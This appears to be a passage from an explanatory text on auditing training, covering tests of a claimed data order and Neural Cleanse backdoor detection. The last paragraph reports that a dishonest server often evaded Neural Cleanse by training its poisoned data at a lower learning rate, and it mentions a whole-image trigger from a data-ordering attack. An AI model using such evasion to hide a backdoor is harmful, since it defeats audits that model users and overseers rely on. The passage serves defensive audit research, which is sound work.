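An auditor may have only the finished model, the training data and a claimed order. Since memorisation fades gradually, the model's loss should on average be slightly lower on examples used later in training. The auditor can calculate the loss on each example and test whether it tends to be lower for examples that supposedly came later. The effect may be tiny, but a large dataset can make it measurable. With a million examples, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.001, so a correlation of −0.005 between loss and claimed position would be strong evidence that the two are related.

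However, this reasoning is sound only if the claimed order is random, which is what the audit is supposed to establish. In an order sorted from high to low loss, the easy examples come last, and most models would do better on them regardless of training order. In the reverse order, the hard examples come last, and their difficulty could hide any benefit from being recent. The auditor could correct for difficulty by subtracting the losses of a second model that trained on the same data in another order.

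The internal traces that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found in a language model raise the same problem. The researchers assigned the names to groups themselves, but if someone else chose the order, a probe might pick up differences in content between early and late examples rather than the order itself. Both kinds of trace would also reveal little about any epoch before the last. They could support or contradict a claim about broad stages of training, but ten attack batches would hardly affect them.

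Another approach is to search the finished model for a backdoor, regardless of the data order used to train it. For each class, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change to images that makes the model assign them to that class. If one class needs an unusually small change, it may be the target of a backdoor. Jia and colleagues found that a dishonest server could often evade this test by using a lower learning rate for its poisoned data. At a hundredth of the normal rate, about half of the models with backdoors passed. The method also assumes a small trigger, but the most successful trigger in the 2021 ordering attack covered the whole image.
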